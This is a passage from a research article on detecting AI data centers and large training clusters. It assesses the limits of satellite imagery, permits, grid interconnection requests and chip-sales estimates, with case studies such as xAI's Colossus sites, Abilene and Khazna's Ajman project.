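Misidentifying the equipment causes much larger errors. When Epoch AI first analysed Microsoft's Fairwater data center in Wisconsin, it mistook air-cooled condensers for evaporative towers and estimated the building's power at 1.5 GW. The error was noticeable because that figure was unrealistic for a building of that size. A mistake that doubled the estimate for an ordinary building might have gone unnoticed, especially in a country where analysts had no documents or company statements to check against.

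The method also fails when there are no fans to count. Amazon's standard data centers have no obvious fans outside, even though a single building can hold tens of thousands of the company's Trainium chips. Epoch AI's cooling model doesn't cover these buildings, so Epoch has to estimate their capacity from other evidence. It expects the design to become less practical as chips use more power in the same space. That is plausible, but for now the gap affects one of the world's largest owners of AI chips.

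### Heim and Pilz's doubts

In late 2024 Lennart Heim and Konstantin Pilz, who study the role of computing power in AI policy, argued that satellite images are of limited use for tracking the spread of that power. According to the Federation of American Scientists' summary of their case, the number of chips, their type and the level of power consumption are difficult to determine from an image. The Federation's report is more favourable and argues that images can verify construction and support broad estimates of capacity. Its author had worked on Epoch AI's project, so its assessment isn't entirely independent.

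Epoch AI's later results answer part of Heim and Pilz's objection. An analyst with a sharp image of a site that has the right type of cooling can usually estimate its power capacity within a factor of 1.4, which is probably better than Heim and Pilz expected. Their objection still holds for power consumption, because a count of cooling towers gives only the most heat the towers could remove.

Epoch AI gets chip types from sales records and company statements, and the images contribute only the building's opening date. The estimated number of chips depends on both the power and the chip type, so errors in either affect it. The estimate is fairly secure at Abilene, where Crusoe had disclosed the chips. For a Chinese site with an unknown mixture of domestic and imported chips, it could easily be wrong by a factor of two or more.

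The Federation suggests that photographs of a building's foundations, taken before the roof goes on, may show where the rows of racks will stand. An analyst could count them to help estimate the number of chips, but the Federation gives no example of anyone checking such a count against the finished building. Heim and Pilz's doubts are therefore well founded for images used alone, but weaker when images are combined with other records.

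### Dating construction

Large building projects follow a predictable order. The Federation of American Scientists lists site clearing, layout, foundations, steel framing, roofing, cladding, installation of cooling and substations, and finally commissioning, when engineers test the systems and bring them into service. All but the last are visible from above. According to Epoch AI, free low-resolution images are available about every three days unless clouds block the view, but sharp images are sporadic. By July 2026 its record for Shackelford included only two sharp images. Dates for the earlier stages can be accurate to within days, but the installation of cooling may go unseen for months unless someone orders a new sharp image.

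The opening date takes more guesswork. By default, Epoch AI assumes that a building starts operating 150 days after its roof is finished, to allow time for installing the racks and networks. If the cooling or power equipment isn't in place by then, Epoch waits for evidence of both. Companies also define "operational" differently, with some counting from when the site first draws power and others from when the first computers are online.

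Satellite images occasionally give more direct signs of whether a building is running. In an August 2026 image of Huawei's Horinger campus, Epoch AI found coloured streaks on some of a building's cooling fans. A satellite camera records each colour at a slightly different moment, so a spinning blade leaves a coloured trace. The streaks helped Epoch AI conclude that the building was running. SynMax's *From Land Clearing to Thermal Signatures* describes a building at the Vineland data center whose rooftop cooling was fully installed but cold in thermal images, which suggests that the building was not running.

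Finished data center buildings can look like working ones, which led Epoch AI to overestimate how much of the Abilene site was running. On 17 April 2026 it estimated that the site was already operating at 0.6 GW, with four of its eight buildings in service. Oracle then published a post implying that only 200 MW of IT power was running, or about 0.3 GW of facility power. Epoch AI's revised *OpenAI Stargate* (2026), dated 23 April, halves the estimate of current capacity and moves the 0.6 GW estimate to late May. Although Abilene is perhaps the most closely watched AI data center in the world, the error was corrected only after Oracle's statement.

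### Ajman

Images have worked better for checking claims about construction. The best-documented case is the data center that Khazna, a large operator in the Middle East, is building in Ajman in the United Arab Emirates. The company announced it in October 2024 as a 100 MW site with 20 data halls and expected it to be operational by the third quarter of 2025.

The Federation of American Scientists compared Khazna's statements with free images from Sentinel-2 and Google Earth. Khazna's first claim was accurate. The company announced on 15 October 2024 that it had broken ground, and an image from the day before shows disturbed earth inside the site's outline.

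On 21 April 2025 Khazna announced that the "steel structures" were complete. An image from 3 April shows unfinished foundations and large stretches of bare ground to the east, and images from 28 May and 10 June show workers still covering the foundation layer. On 22 August what looks like the steel frame was still only nearing completion, and some of the eastern part was exposed. The Federation allows that Khazna may have meant something else by "steel structures". If Khazna meant the frame, the announcement was at least four months early.

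The opening was also delayed. In April 2025 Khazna said it would complete an "initial project phase" in December 2026, more than a year after its original target for the whole site. The Federation thinks the original schedule was never realistic, because most data centers take 18 to 30 months from concept to commissioning and Khazna had allowed 15.

The company announced the new date, so observers didn't need satellites to learn of the delay. The images mainly helped show that the new date was believable, unlike the claim about the steel. They also showed fenced construction yards on the site in May 2024, five months before the announcement, but nobody could have told from the yards that a data center was coming.

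### SynMax and the delayed American sites

The largest public dispute over construction dates began on 16 April 2026, when the Financial Times reported on findings by SynMax, a company that sells satellite analysis of energy and shipping. PYMNTS's *Permitting Hurdles and Labor Shortages Threaten AI Data Center Timelines* says that almost 40% of US data center projects were at risk of falling behind schedule. Tom's Hardware's *Analytics group signals possible delays at 40% of AI data center construction* (2026) adds that the projects were due in 2026 and that a delay meant finishing more than three months late. Microsoft and OpenAI were among the companies involved.

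SynMax described its result more strongly. *You Knew Before the Financial Times Did*, SynMax's advertisement for the service behind the findings, says that about 40% of "2026 energy projects" "are running behind schedule". The accounts of the method also differ. Tom's Hardware reports that the images were checked against permits, public statements and interviews. SynMax insists that it used observation alone, with no interviews or permits, so the Financial Times may have done the cross-checking.

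SynMax records when land clearing starts and when the first structure goes up. It then uses the build times of earlier projects to calculate a range of likely opening dates and a median. It published four examples, with observations up to 23 April 2026:

| Unit | Land clearing | First structure | Proposed opening | SynMax's median estimate | Months from clearing to estimate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
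| DC01 | 3 Sep 2025 | 3 Mar 2026 | 30 Jun 2026 | 20 Apr 2027 | 20 |
| CLT04 | 13 Mar 2026 | None yet | 30 Jun 2026 | 12 Dec 2027 | 21 |
| CMH-02-1 | 12 Jul 2025 | 13 Nov 2025 | 30 Jun 2026 | 31 Dec 2026 | 18 |
| CMH-02-2 | 21 Feb 2026 | 24 Mar 2026 | 31 Dec 2027 | 11 May 2027 | 15 |

CLT04 is the clearest case of delay, because it had no structures ten weeks before its opening date and will miss that date. The forecast for CMH-02-2 is seven months earlier than the company's own date, so the method doesn't always predict delays.

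The companies denied that OpenAI's sites were delayed. OpenAI told the Financial Times that its build-out was "on schedule and we will accelerate from here". Oracle said every data center it was developing for OpenAI was on time, and SB Energy said the site it is building in Milam County, Texas, was on schedule. Construction executives, however, reported a shortage of electricians and pipe fitters.

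Shackelford is the best place to test these claims because other observers have followed it. Tom's Hardware says the whole 1.4 GW campus is due for delivery in the second half of 2026. In early April, SynMax's images showed six cleared plots, with signs of building on only one. SynMax expected the first building in 2027, or by the end of 2026 at the earliest. But Epoch AI reports that Vantage, the campus's developer, had promised only the first building for late 2026, and that "delivery" meant handing the finished building to the tenant. Oracle could therefore be on schedule even if the campus was years from completion. Part of the supposed delay seems to come from applying the first building's date to all ten buildings.

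The two groups also saw different amounts of progress. In an image from 14 April, Epoch AI found steel framing under way on three buildings and roofing on one of them. The builders may have moved quickly in the intervening days, or SynMax may have required more evidence before counting a building as started.

Later evidence partly supports SynMax. A Texas state filing lists 15 February 2027 as the completion date for the first building's construction. Epoch AI adds six months for installation and testing, so it expects the building to open in August 2027. That estimate may be too cautious. By 4 September 2026, Epoch AI could see that the first five buildings had complete roofs and that three appeared to be receiving cooling units and generators. Epoch AI usually allows 150 days after roofing, which would have the first building running by about the beginning of February 2027. Both dates are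 in 2027, as SynMax predicted, but the handover to Oracle could still have come close to the promised date.

The headline figure of 40% is harder to judge than any single site. Some delay is normal. Axios' *Global AI data center boom hits delays* (2026) cites figures from the research firm Sightline showing that more than a quarter of the 110 projects due in 2025 came late. The percentage also depends on which projects are counted. In SynMax's *Data Center Construction Trends* (2026), nearly 600 projects had at first claimed a 2026 opening, but SynMax considered only about 200 of them likely to open that year. If all the announced projects are counted, about two-thirds would miss the year.

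The same report gives a reason to be cautious about SynMax's forecasts. It examined 138 US projects due in 2025 and found that the median build time had fallen five months below earlier assumptions, with large sites going up as fast as small ones. That is more than the three-month margin that counted as a delay. If builders have sped up again since then, forecasts based on past projects will label some punctual sites as late. SynMax also sells the forecasts, so it has a commercial interest in the result. The best test will be to compare its median dates with the buildings' actual opening dates.

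### How early the warning comes

Build times determine how much notice a government could get from images. Google began clearing land at Omaha in November 2021, and Epoch AI dates the first building's opening to April 2024, 28 months later. At Abilene, construction began in the second quarter of 2024, and OpenAI was training models on the first racks by the middle of 2025, only a little over a year later.

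The largest campuses take longer to reach full size. When Epoch AI launched its database in November 2025, it found that sites took 1 to 3.6 years from the start of construction to reach 1 GW of facility power. The shortest time was a projection for Colossus 2. Epoch AI's *OpenAI Stargate Milam* (2026) gives a median of 2 to 2.5 years from land clearing to 1 GW. Clearing at Milam began in September 2025, which suggests it would reach 1 GW around the start of 2028. Epoch AI chose the end of 2028 because delays are more common than early finishes and its record of past projects is still short. State filings listed October 2026 as the delivery date for the first building, so part of the campus could be in use two years before the rest.

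A government that knows what a site is for can therefore expect one to two and a half years between the start of land clearing and the arrival of the first computers. It would have less time if it had to recognise the site from images alone, because cleared land could be for almost anything, and the cooling units and generators that distinguish a data center arrive near the end of construction. At Omaha's second building, Epoch AI saw the first cooling towers in an image from 29 July 2024 and judged the building operational on 19 November, less than four months later. At the third building, two towers had fans by October 2025, and the estimated opening was June 2026.

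Some companies have shortened the process. Meta has put AI chips and prefabricated power and cooling equipment in large weatherproof tents while its permanent buildings were still under construction. SynMax observed land clearing at one such site on 27 April 2025 and the first structures eight weeks later, and it ranks the project as the fastest of the 138. It excludes the tent projects from its median build times as outliers. A government estimating how soon a training run could happen would want to include them, because a forecast based on ordinary buildings would be most wrong about these projects.

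Replacing the chips in an existing building could take even less time and leave no trace of construction. If Google put the chips from Omaha's third building into the first, and the first building's cooling and wiring could support them, its computing capacity would rise from about 40,000 H100-equivalents to 111,000 without changing its estimated power. Images of the roof would give analysts no reason to revise the estimate.

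## What permits and grid requests show

Public records can often identify a data center before satellite images can. In the United States, a developer needs permission from several local, state and regional bodies, and usually has to tell them what it plans to build and how much power the site will need. These records can give a site's location, size and schedule, but they are less useful for finding out who will use the computers.

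### The documents and when they appear

An interconnection request is an application to a utility or grid operator to connect a large new electrical load. Developers have good reason to apply early because new substations and power lines take a long time to build. Memphis's utility, MLGW (2025), requires an engineering study, paid for by the applicant, for any new load of 5 MW or more. A frontier-scale cluster uses far more than that, so it would need a study if it drew its power from the grid. For the largest loads, the board of the Tennessee Valley Authority (TVA), the federal company that supplies MLGW with electricity, must also approve the request. Each step can produce a public document with a figure in megawatts.

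Air permits are usually better evidence of what a developer will install. Data centers normally need them because their backup diesel generators pollute the air, and Epoch AI uses the permits to find the number and capacity of the generators. For example, the Alabama Department of Environmental Management's *Synthetic Minor Operating Permit* (2025) for a data center in Montgomery covers emergency diesel engines of more than 2,237 kW each. Forty engines of that size would provide at least 89 MW of backup power.

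Developers often install enough backup generators to run the whole site at its peak, so the generators' total capacity is a reasonable estimate of the site's power. But some sites have much less backup, and Epoch AI finds that this is increasingly true of the largest AI data centers. At a frontier site, generator capacity is therefore better treated as a lower bound on the site's power than as an estimate of it.

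Regulators can approve these permits quickly. Virginia's environmental regulator approved a data center in Hanover County 22 days after it judged the application complete (Virginia DEQ, 2025). An earlier permit, for additional generators at a Microsoft site, took 19 days (Virginia DEQ, 2023). That permit replaced one only three months old, so a series of permits can show how a campus is growing.

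A developer normally needs the air permit before it installs the equipment it covers, but the rest of the site may already be being built. At Abilene, Crusoe applied for its gas plant's permit a few months after construction began. Small sites may not need a permit. TDEC's *Data Centers*, a guide from Tennessee's environmental regulator, describes an exemption for sources that emit less than five tons a year of any regulated pollutant.

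Permit applications often include blueprints, the address, the number of planned buildings and the owner's name. A state construction filing gave the completion date for Shackelford's first building, and a permit gave the water flow that Epoch AI used to check its estimate for Omaha. Epoch AI also cites a tax agreement for Goodnight, another Crusoe data center, as a useful source.

| Record | Usual timing | What it can reveal |
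|---|---|---|
| Interconnection request | Before construction or early in it | Power requested |
| Utility board papers | Between the request and the connection | Power approved, new substations, expected dates |
| Tax agreement | Before construction or early in it | Developer, location, planned investment |
| Air permit | Before generators or turbines go in | Number and size of the machines |
| Building permit | Before and during construction | Blueprints, number of buildings, expected dates |
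| Water permit | Before the cooling system runs | Water flow, which indicates cooling capacity |

Epoch AI considers permits one of the most reliable sources on future plans, but developers can change those plans. In January 2025, for example, Microsoft paused construction on the second phase of its Fairwater data center in Wisconsin. An analyst relying only on the permits would still have expected that phase on the original schedule.

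### Who is behind the application

Applicants often file under the name of a little-known company. The Alabama permit went to "Dotier, LLC", and the one in Hanover County, Virginia, went to "CLOP Ashland VA LLC", at an office suite in Excelsior, Minnesota. The other Virginia permit, from the same regulator, went to Microsoft Corporation under its own name.

Property developers often set up a separate company for each project, to limit their liability and make borrowing easier. This also makes the project harder to find by searching for the parent company's name. Analysts can sometimes link the project to its parent through a shared address, a contact person or a public hearing. In Memphis, the air permit for xAI's turbines is in the name of CTC Property LLC, which the Memphis Flyer identifies as xAI's real estate affiliate.

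Confidentiality agreements can keep local officials from talking about a project before the company files anything. The Southern Environmental Law Center (2025) says the process that brought xAI to Memphis was closed to the public and surprised even some local leaders. A county commissioner later asked for a list of everyone who had signed a confidentiality agreement, according to the Memphis Flyer.

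Even when an analyst traces the parent company, that company may be only the landlord. Abilene's construction documents lead to Crusoe, but OpenAI uses the computers. Air regulators have little reason to ask who the tenant is, because a generator's emissions don't depend on who rents the chips.

### Colossus in Memphis

The Colossus data center, owned by xAI (now SpaceXAI), is a good test of these records because its utility, regulators and opponents all documented it. xAI put it in a former Electrolux factory and began operations in June 2024, around the time the public learned of the project. Because the building already existed, there was no land clearing that could have revealed the project earlier.

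xAI's requests for grid power grew in steps. In 2024, the local television station WREG reported that MLGW would increase the capacity of a nearby substation to 50 MW by 1 August. An MLGW fact sheet from that year describes a request for another 100 MW, for a total of 150 MW. The additional power required a new substation, approval by TVA's board, and a commitment from xAI to reduce its use when the grid was short of power. By January 2025, xAI had asked for 150 MW more and was running temporary generators while it waited, according to Fortune (2025).

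On 5 May 2025, MLGW reported that the site was receiving its first 150 MW, with 8 MW coming from an existing substation and 142 MW from a new one that xAI had paid for. A second new substation was under construction to supply another 150 MW, which MLGW expected to provide by December if TVA approved.

These figures would have been enough to identify the site as important. The Federation of American Scientists lists Colossus at 300 MW and 200,000 GPUs, or 1,500 watts per GPU. At that rate, 150 MW could support 100,000 GPUs. If they were H100s, that would be about twice the cluster threshold in Executive Order 14110. But the first utility documents appeared at about the time the site opened, so they would have given a government little or no advance notice.

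The grid figures also left out much of the power that xAI had. In August 2024, community groups and their lawyers wrote to the county health department that they had counted at least 18 gas turbines on the site (Pearson, Adams, Cupples and colleagues, 2024, *xAI's Turbines Likely Require Air Permits*). They could identify four from the property line as 16 MW models. The other 14 were reportedly 2.5 MW each, though that figure came from a social media user's reading of satellite images. Together, the 18 turbines would provide 99 MW, enough for about 66,000 GPUs.

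Accounts differ on whether xAI had permission for the turbines. The Federation says that xAI "was offered permits" in 2024 for 15 temporary turbines, and that the larger number found later broke the terms. The county's record contradicts this. On 1 August 2024, a county attorney answered a records request by relaying that the health department had no construction or operating applications for the address and no notes of meetings about the project. Later that month, The Daily Memphian's *Permits not required for temporary xAI turbines* (2024) also reported, citing the department, that the turbines had no air permit.

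xAI first applied in the winter of 2024–25, about six months after it began running turbines, according to Wittenberg (2025), in *Musk’s xAI gets air permit for Memphis supercomputer*. The public learned that xAI meant to keep turbines for the long term only when a newspaper obtained the application, as Hardiman, in *With xAI intending to keep turbines, community concerned about pollution*, recounts. The county issued the permit on 2 July 2025. It covered 15 permanent turbines, and the health department considered the temporary ones irrelevant to the application, according to the Memphis Flyer. The Federation seems to have confused these 15 permanent turbines with the temporary ones that xAI had been running without a permit.

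In April 2025, the Southern Environmental Law Center's *New images reveal Elon Musk’s xAI datacenter has nearly doubled its number* reported that aerial photographs taken on 31 March showed 35 turbines at the site, more than xAI had applied for. Local officials had claimed that only 15 were operating. Thermal images taken in April showed that nearly all 35 were hot, according to the NAACP, a civil rights organisation that challenged the permit.

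The legal dispute was over whether temporary turbines needed a permit. Officials said an exemption allowed xAI to run them for up to 364 days. At a news conference reported by Fortune (2025), a lawyer for the opponents said no such exemption existed for turbines. Federal law does exempt some movable "nonroad engines", but not engines that are subject to federal standards for new pollution sources. Pearson and colleagues pointed out that those standards cover turbines burning more than 10 million British thermal units of fuel an hour, and that each 16 MW turbine burns about 155 million.

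Wittenberg (2025) reports in *Enviros appeal permit for Musk's xAI turbines* that the health department sided with xAI. In December 2025, the county's air pollution board dismissed an appeal against the permit by six votes to one. The following month, the US Environmental Protection Agency wrote in a new rule that it had historically treated even portable turbines as stationary sources, according to a letter published by the Senate Environment and Public Works Committee. This supports the opponents' reading. But under the county's interpretation, a company could run a large power plant for almost a year without applying for an air permit.

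Later records match the photographs much better. The Federation counted 12 turbines in a satellite image from 19 October 2025, and xAI told WREG that it had shut down all the temporary ones. Almost six months later, on 7 April 2026, the Shelby County Health Department's *Public Notice* (2026) announced that CTC Property had asked to reduce the number of permitted turbines from 15 to 12, the same number the Federation had counted.

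The permits and utility documents show how much power each source can supply but not how xAI combines them, so the total the site can use is still unclear. If the 12 turbines, which add up to 192 MW, run alongside 300 MW from the grid, the total is 492 MW. But xAI has agreed to take less from the grid when demand is high, so it may use the turbines mainly to replace that power, which would keep the total closer to 300 MW.

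### Why request totals overstate what developers will build

The early requests for Colossus understated how large the site would become, but requests across a whole region usually overstate growth. Texas Public Radio reported that by late July 2026, large users had requested 474 GW from the Texas grid, and roughly 90% of the requests came from data centers. The most the grid has ever supplied at once is a little over 90 GW.

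That would mean about 427 GW of data centers. Epoch AI estimates that an AI data center typically costs $30 billion per GW of facility power, so building all of them would cost nearly $13 trillion. *Texas’ First Data-Center Permit After The Freeze Went To SpaceX’s $24B Starbase* (Kern, 2026) quotes the chair of the Texas utility commission as saying that "a lot of that load will not actually come here."

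Grid requests can overstate what will be built, partly because a developer can request power for several sites and build only where it gets the best offer. Other applicants may not have land or a customer yet. Senate Bill 6, a Texas law signed in 2025, is meant to discourage such requests. Applicants must now pay for most of the grid upgrades they need, prove that they control a site and disclose any duplicate requests elsewhere in Texas. They don't have to disclose requests in other states, so a developer choosing between Texas and Oklahoma would still inflate both states' totals.

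The state's audit should give a better idea of how many requests are serious. Governor Greg Abbott ordered it on 3 August 2026 (Cobler, 2026, *Texas data center projects must stop until state audits them*), and ERCOT, the grid operator, aimed to deliver its reports by 10 December. The full findings were still not public in late November, so the number of duplicates remains unknown.

ERCOT's preliminary sorting suggests how much of the queue is speculative. KERA News' *ERCOT to survey more than 400 data centers* (2026) reports that ERCOT accepted 362 large users into its first study group, called Batch Zero, and left out 373. The accepted projects total 191.8 GW and the excluded ones more than 300 GW, so ERCOT left out about 60% of the requested power. The excluded projects were also larger, averaging over 800 MW compared with about 530 MW for the accepted ones.

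These numbers could change because some applicants have disputed their exclusion. An excluded project might also still go ahead later. The accepted requests alone would be about double the grid's record demand, so Batch Zero probably also contains many projects that nobody will build. ERCOT has to check that each project is ready, for example by asking for permits and a lease or deed, before it studies how much power the project can have.

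No one can yet calculate a completion rate for this queue, because most of the projects haven't had time to finish. The closest figure is SynMax's estimate that about a third of the US projects announced for 2026 were likely to open that year. But that estimate covers only on-time openings, and some of the delayed projects will open later. The completion rate is probably lower for power requests than for announced projects, since many developers request power before they announce anything.

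This uncertainty is a bigger problem for grid planners than for a government watching for frontier training runs. Planners who rely on the total in the queue may build power lines that nobody needs. A government that watches five sites when only one will be built wastes some satellite images, but it can stop watching the other four when no construction starts. For early warning, missing a site because it never joined the queue is a worse error.

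### Power plants that bypass the queue

A developer that generates its own electricity doesn't have to wait for a grid connection. Kern gives the example of a gas plant that Chevron is building for Microsoft with no connection to the grid. But gas turbines normally need an air permit, so an analyst who finds nothing in the utility's records can check the air regulator's. The permit lists the turbines, and their combined capacity is an upper limit on the power they can supply.

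In September 2026, a month after he halted grid connections, Texas Governor Greg Abbott also told the state's environmental regulator to stop issuing air and other permits for the same data centers. Within days, the regulator mailed preliminary approvals for three gas projects meant to supply data centers, according to a report by the campaign groups FracTracker and Public Citizen that Kern cites. Abbott's press secretary replied that the state had approved no permits. Normal review resumed on 16 November, and the first data center permit after that appears to have gone to SpaceX, for a $24 billion project at its Starbase site.

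Colossus 2, xAI's second data center in Memphis, shows that grid records can be very misleading. In May 2025, MLGW said that xAI had first asked for 260 MW there and had since discussed up to 1.1 GW, but had not submitted a final request. On 22 July, MLGW (2025) reported that it was supplying the address with about 0.5 MW, enough for only a few hundred GPUs. Epoch AI now estimates the site's computing capacity at about 1.1 million H100-equivalents.

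Most of the evidence was across the state line in Southaven, Mississippi. A complaint by the NAACP alleges that xAI and a subsidiary, MZX Tech LLC, installed 27 gas turbines there between August and December 2025 without an air permit, to power Colossus 2. The Senate Environment and Public Works Committee's *xAI operated dozens of unpermitted gas turbines in vulnerable communities* reports that the turbines had a capacity of nearly 500 MW and ran on the trailers that had brought them. Both accounts come from critics, and xAI maintains that it complies with all applicable laws. In March 2026, when the first turbines had already been running for months, Mississippi's permit board approved 41 turbines for an xAI subsidiary. Hardiman covers the decision in *XAI Mississippi air permit appealed by SELC*.

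At Abilene's ratio of power to computing, 500 MW could support about 430,000 H100-equivalents, which would perform 1e26 operations in about four days at 35% utilization. An analyst searching official records for that much computing would have needed to look in a different state, under a different company's name, and would still have found no air permit for the turbines until 2026.

There were earlier clues. MLGW said in May 2025 that xAI had asked for more natural gas at the Colossus 2 site, though it had made no final request for electricity. By July, documents showed that xAI was considering 40 to 90 turbines for the site, according to Wittenberg, and an xAI manager told a Memphis club that "we are copying and pasting what we did" at the first site. A government that wants to detect such plants early should monitor requests for gas as well as electricity, and check satellite images of the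 surrounding area for turbines.

### Access to records outside the United States

Access to permits is uneven even within the United States. Many local governments post permits in searchable online databases, but in Memphis, anyone who wanted to read the application behind the April 2026 notice had to visit the health department's pollution control office during working hours. An analyst also has to know which office to ask, because Tennessee leaves air permits in Memphis, Nashville and two other areas to local agencies.

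Epoch AI finds that rules and publication practices vary even more between countries. Where it can't get permits, it has much less information about a site's future, especially before construction begins. At Ajman in the United Arab Emirates, the Federation of American Scientists worked from Khazna's announcements and satellite images. The Federation had no figures like MLGW's for Memphis, which gave each substation's capacity and the date when more power should arrive.

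A government can usually obtain the permits and grid applications for sites on its own territory, even when they are not public. For a site abroad, it may have to rely on what the other country publishes. The lack of public records therefore matters most for foreign sites, where the government also has no power to require the provider to report.

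## What chip shipments, financing and hiring show

A data center that stays out of the grid queue still needs chips, and few companies can make them. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) points out that the Taiwanese company TSMC produces almost all the world's advanced processors, and that only SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron make the fast memory that AI chips need. Analysts can work from these suppliers' sales towards the buyers, even in countries that publish no permits. They can count the world's AI chips fairly well and identify the buyers of most of them, but finding out where the chips went next is much harder.

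### From revenue to chips

Nvidia, the largest seller, doesn't regularly publish how many AI chips it ships. But it reports its revenue from data-center computing every quarter, and Epoch AI converts that revenue into chips:

number of chips = computing revenue × one model's share of that revenue ÷ average price

The shares come mostly from executives' comments on earnings calls, and the prices from press reports and analysts. Sales of the H20, a slower chip Nvidia designed for China, are easy to estimate because the chip has its own revenue figure, $4.6 billion in spring 2025. Epoch AI assumes a price of $10,000 to $13,000, which gives about 350,000 to 460,000 chips. H100 sales are harder to estimate, with reported prices ranging from $20,000 to $40,000, partly because some include the server around the chip. Epoch uses $25,000 to $32,000 for 2024.

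In late 2025 Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, said the company had shipped 4 million Hopper chips (the H100 and H200) and 3 million of the newer Blackwell chips outside China. Epoch's model estimated 4.3 million Hoppers and 2.54 million Blackwells, so it overcounted Hoppers by about 8% and undercounted Blackwells by about 15%. If each Blackwell is counted as roughly 2.5 H100s, the model's estimate of total computing capacity was about 7% too low. The comparison isn't fully independent, because Epoch had used Huang's figures to adjust the price it assumed for Hoppers. Huang also described the 3 million Blackwells as 6 million GPUs, because he counted the two pieces of silicon in each package separately.

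Estimating the number of Google's chips, called TPUs, takes more steps because Google buys them through the chip company Broadcom and discloses no volumes. Broadcom reported $12.2 billion of AI chip revenue in its 2024 financial year and attributed 65% to 70% of such revenue to custom processors. Epoch subtracts what other customers spent and estimates that Google spent $7 billion to $7.5 billion. It then estimates the price of each TPU by adding Broadcom's profit to the estimated production cost. For the newest model in its data, that price is about $12,000, while one research firm estimates $8,000. The lower price would mean 50% more chips for the same spending.

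The largest known error is Epoch's January 2026 estimate that Amazon had 2.5 million Trainium2 chips, which was 1.8 times the 1.4 million Amazon disclosed a month later. Epoch had used satellite images and Amazon's statements to count about a million chips at two large sites that serve Anthropic, and then made assumptions about how much of the total those sites represented. The error came mainly from what Epoch assumed about the chips it couldn't see.

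Parts suppliers can provide an earlier count. Almost every AI chip needs advanced packaging, the step that joins the processor to its memory, and TSMC does most of this work. In February 2025 Morgan Stanley used TSMC's packaging plans to forecast 1.1 million Trainium2 chips for that year. The research firm SemiAnalysis later estimated 2025 production at about four times the 2024 level. Together, these figures imply a two-year total of just under 1.4 million, which matched Amazon's disclosure a year after the forecast. The packaging forecast did better here than an estimate based on finished data centers, though one success doesn't prove the method.

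Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Components Explorer* (2026) describes a database that tracks how much processor, memory and packaging output the leading chip designers use. Epoch's *AI chip components documentation* explains that the parts are dated to the quarter when manufacturers used them. A surge in parts should therefore appear before the finished chips go on sale. It would show that Nvidia or Google was about to have more chips, but not who would buy Nvidia's.

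### Who bought them

Epoch AI estimates each company's share of the chips, starting from Nvidia's statements to investors. For most of 2025, Nvidia attributed about half its data-center revenue to large cloud companies, a group that seems to exclude Meta. Bloomberg and Omdia have estimated individual companies' purchases, mostly for 2024. Epoch combines these sources and adjusts them until they are consistent. It estimates that Microsoft accounted for 21% of Nvidia's data-center revenue in 2025, Meta for about 13%, Amazon and Google for about 9% each, and Oracle for 7% to 8%.

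Few companies have disclosed their purchases, so these shares are hard to check. Meta said in January 2024 that it planned to buy 340,000 Hoppers that year, which would have been about 12.5% of Epoch's estimate of Hopper sales. That is close to Epoch's figure of 11% for Meta's share of revenue in 2024, but Meta never confirmed that it bought that many.

Koopmanschap and Barten, of the Existential Risk Observatory, use Epoch's data to ask how many chips remain unexplained. They find that Epoch had traced 15.7 million of 20.2 million chips to the company that owned them. They call the unit "chips", but the figures appear to be in H100-equivalents. Epoch estimates that by the end of 2025, China had legally acquired about 400,000 H100-equivalents of Nvidia chips and about 710,000 of Huawei chips. Together these come to 1.11 million, very close to the 1.12 million that Koopmanschap and Barten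 attribute to China. A count of physical chips would be at least twice as high, because Huawei shipped about 1.25 million in 2024 and 2025, and Nvidia shipped about a million H20s in 2024 alone.

The 15.7 million also matches Epoch's estimates for just seven companies. The five largest owners held 71% of the world's AI computing capacity at the end of 2025, according to Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI*. Adding xAI and CoreWeave, a company that rents out AI chips, accounts for the rest:

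| Owner | Million H100-equivalents, end of 2025 |
|---|---|
| Microsoft, Amazon, Google, Meta and Oracle | 14.3 |
| CoreWeave | 0.85 |
| xAI | 0.55 |
| Chinese customers, through official channels | 1.12 |
| Everyone else | 3.36 |

These totals are already old. Epoch AI's *AI chips* reports that the computing power of the chips sold each quarter has grown about 2.5 times a year since 2024. Broadcom's TPU shipments alone reached 2 million H100-equivalents in the third quarter of 2026, a fifth of what all the makers in Epoch's data sold in 2025. If total sales grew 2.5 times in 2026, that would add about 25 million H100-equivalents and bring the world total to around 45 million. Based on this extrapolation, the 20.2 million is probably less than half the present stock.

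### How large a cluster the remainder could hide

Most of the 3.36 million H100-equivalents in the last row probably belong to ordinary companies that Epoch hasn't separated out. The row includes dozens of smaller AI cloud companies, such as Nebius, Lambda and Nscale, and projects promoted by governments outside the United States. Tesla alone has disclosed 120,000 H100-equivalents. Koopmanschap and Barten expect that analysts could trace much of the remainder, including China's part, leaving "on the order of a million" unaccounted for. They treat that figure as a rough upper bound on the size of the largest hidden cluster.

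The bound is still high enough to allow a frontier training run. A million H100-equivalents is about the capacity of the whole Abilene site, and at 35% utilization it would perform 1e26 operations in less than two days. If the unexplained share has stayed the same while the total stock has grown to around 45 million, the bound is now above two million.

The remainder also depends on accurate counting. In April 2026 Epoch AI corrected a mistake that had counted Oracle's Nvidia chips twice, under both "Oracle" and "Other". The correction removed about a million H100-equivalents, or 5% of the world total. A cluster of 100,000 H100-equivalents is only 0.5% of 20.2 million, so errors in the count could easily hide it. Epoch's totals also omit smaller chip makers, which it thinks account for less than 10% of the world's AI computing capacity. A government can use chip sales to rule out a secret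 cluster several times the size of Abilene, but not one just large enough for a frontier run.

Even this conclusion covers only clusters with an unknown owner. One of the seven companies could build an undeclared site with chips that analysts had already assigned to that company. The chip totals would still match, because analysts can know that Microsoft owns a chip without knowing which building it is in.

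### Where the chips are and who uses them

Koopmanschap and Barten report that Epoch AI has identified the facilities that hold about 15% of the world's AI chips, or 3 million H100-equivalents. So at least 12.7 million have a known owner but no known building. Epoch doesn't estimate which countries each owner's chips are in, and American companies often build abroad.

The company that owns the chips is also not always the one that uses them. OpenAI and Anthropic rent most of their computing, so Epoch assigns it to the cloud companies. Google's chips serve its AI laboratory, its other products and outside customers, and Epoch doesn't know how these uses rank. Site-based counts have the same problem. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025) found that about three-quarters of AI supercomputer performance was in the United States and 15% was in China, but noted that customers can use many of these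 systems remotely.

The best public evidence about a user of compute comes from OpenAI, which has disclosed that its total power capacity grew from 0.2 GW in late 2023 to 0.6 GW a year later, and had reached 1.9 GW when 2025 ended. Epoch AI converts the last figure to 1.7 million H100-equivalents, which would be about 8% of the world's stock, though OpenAI owned very little of this capacity. The total covers both training and inference and doesn't show how OpenAI divides it among sites.

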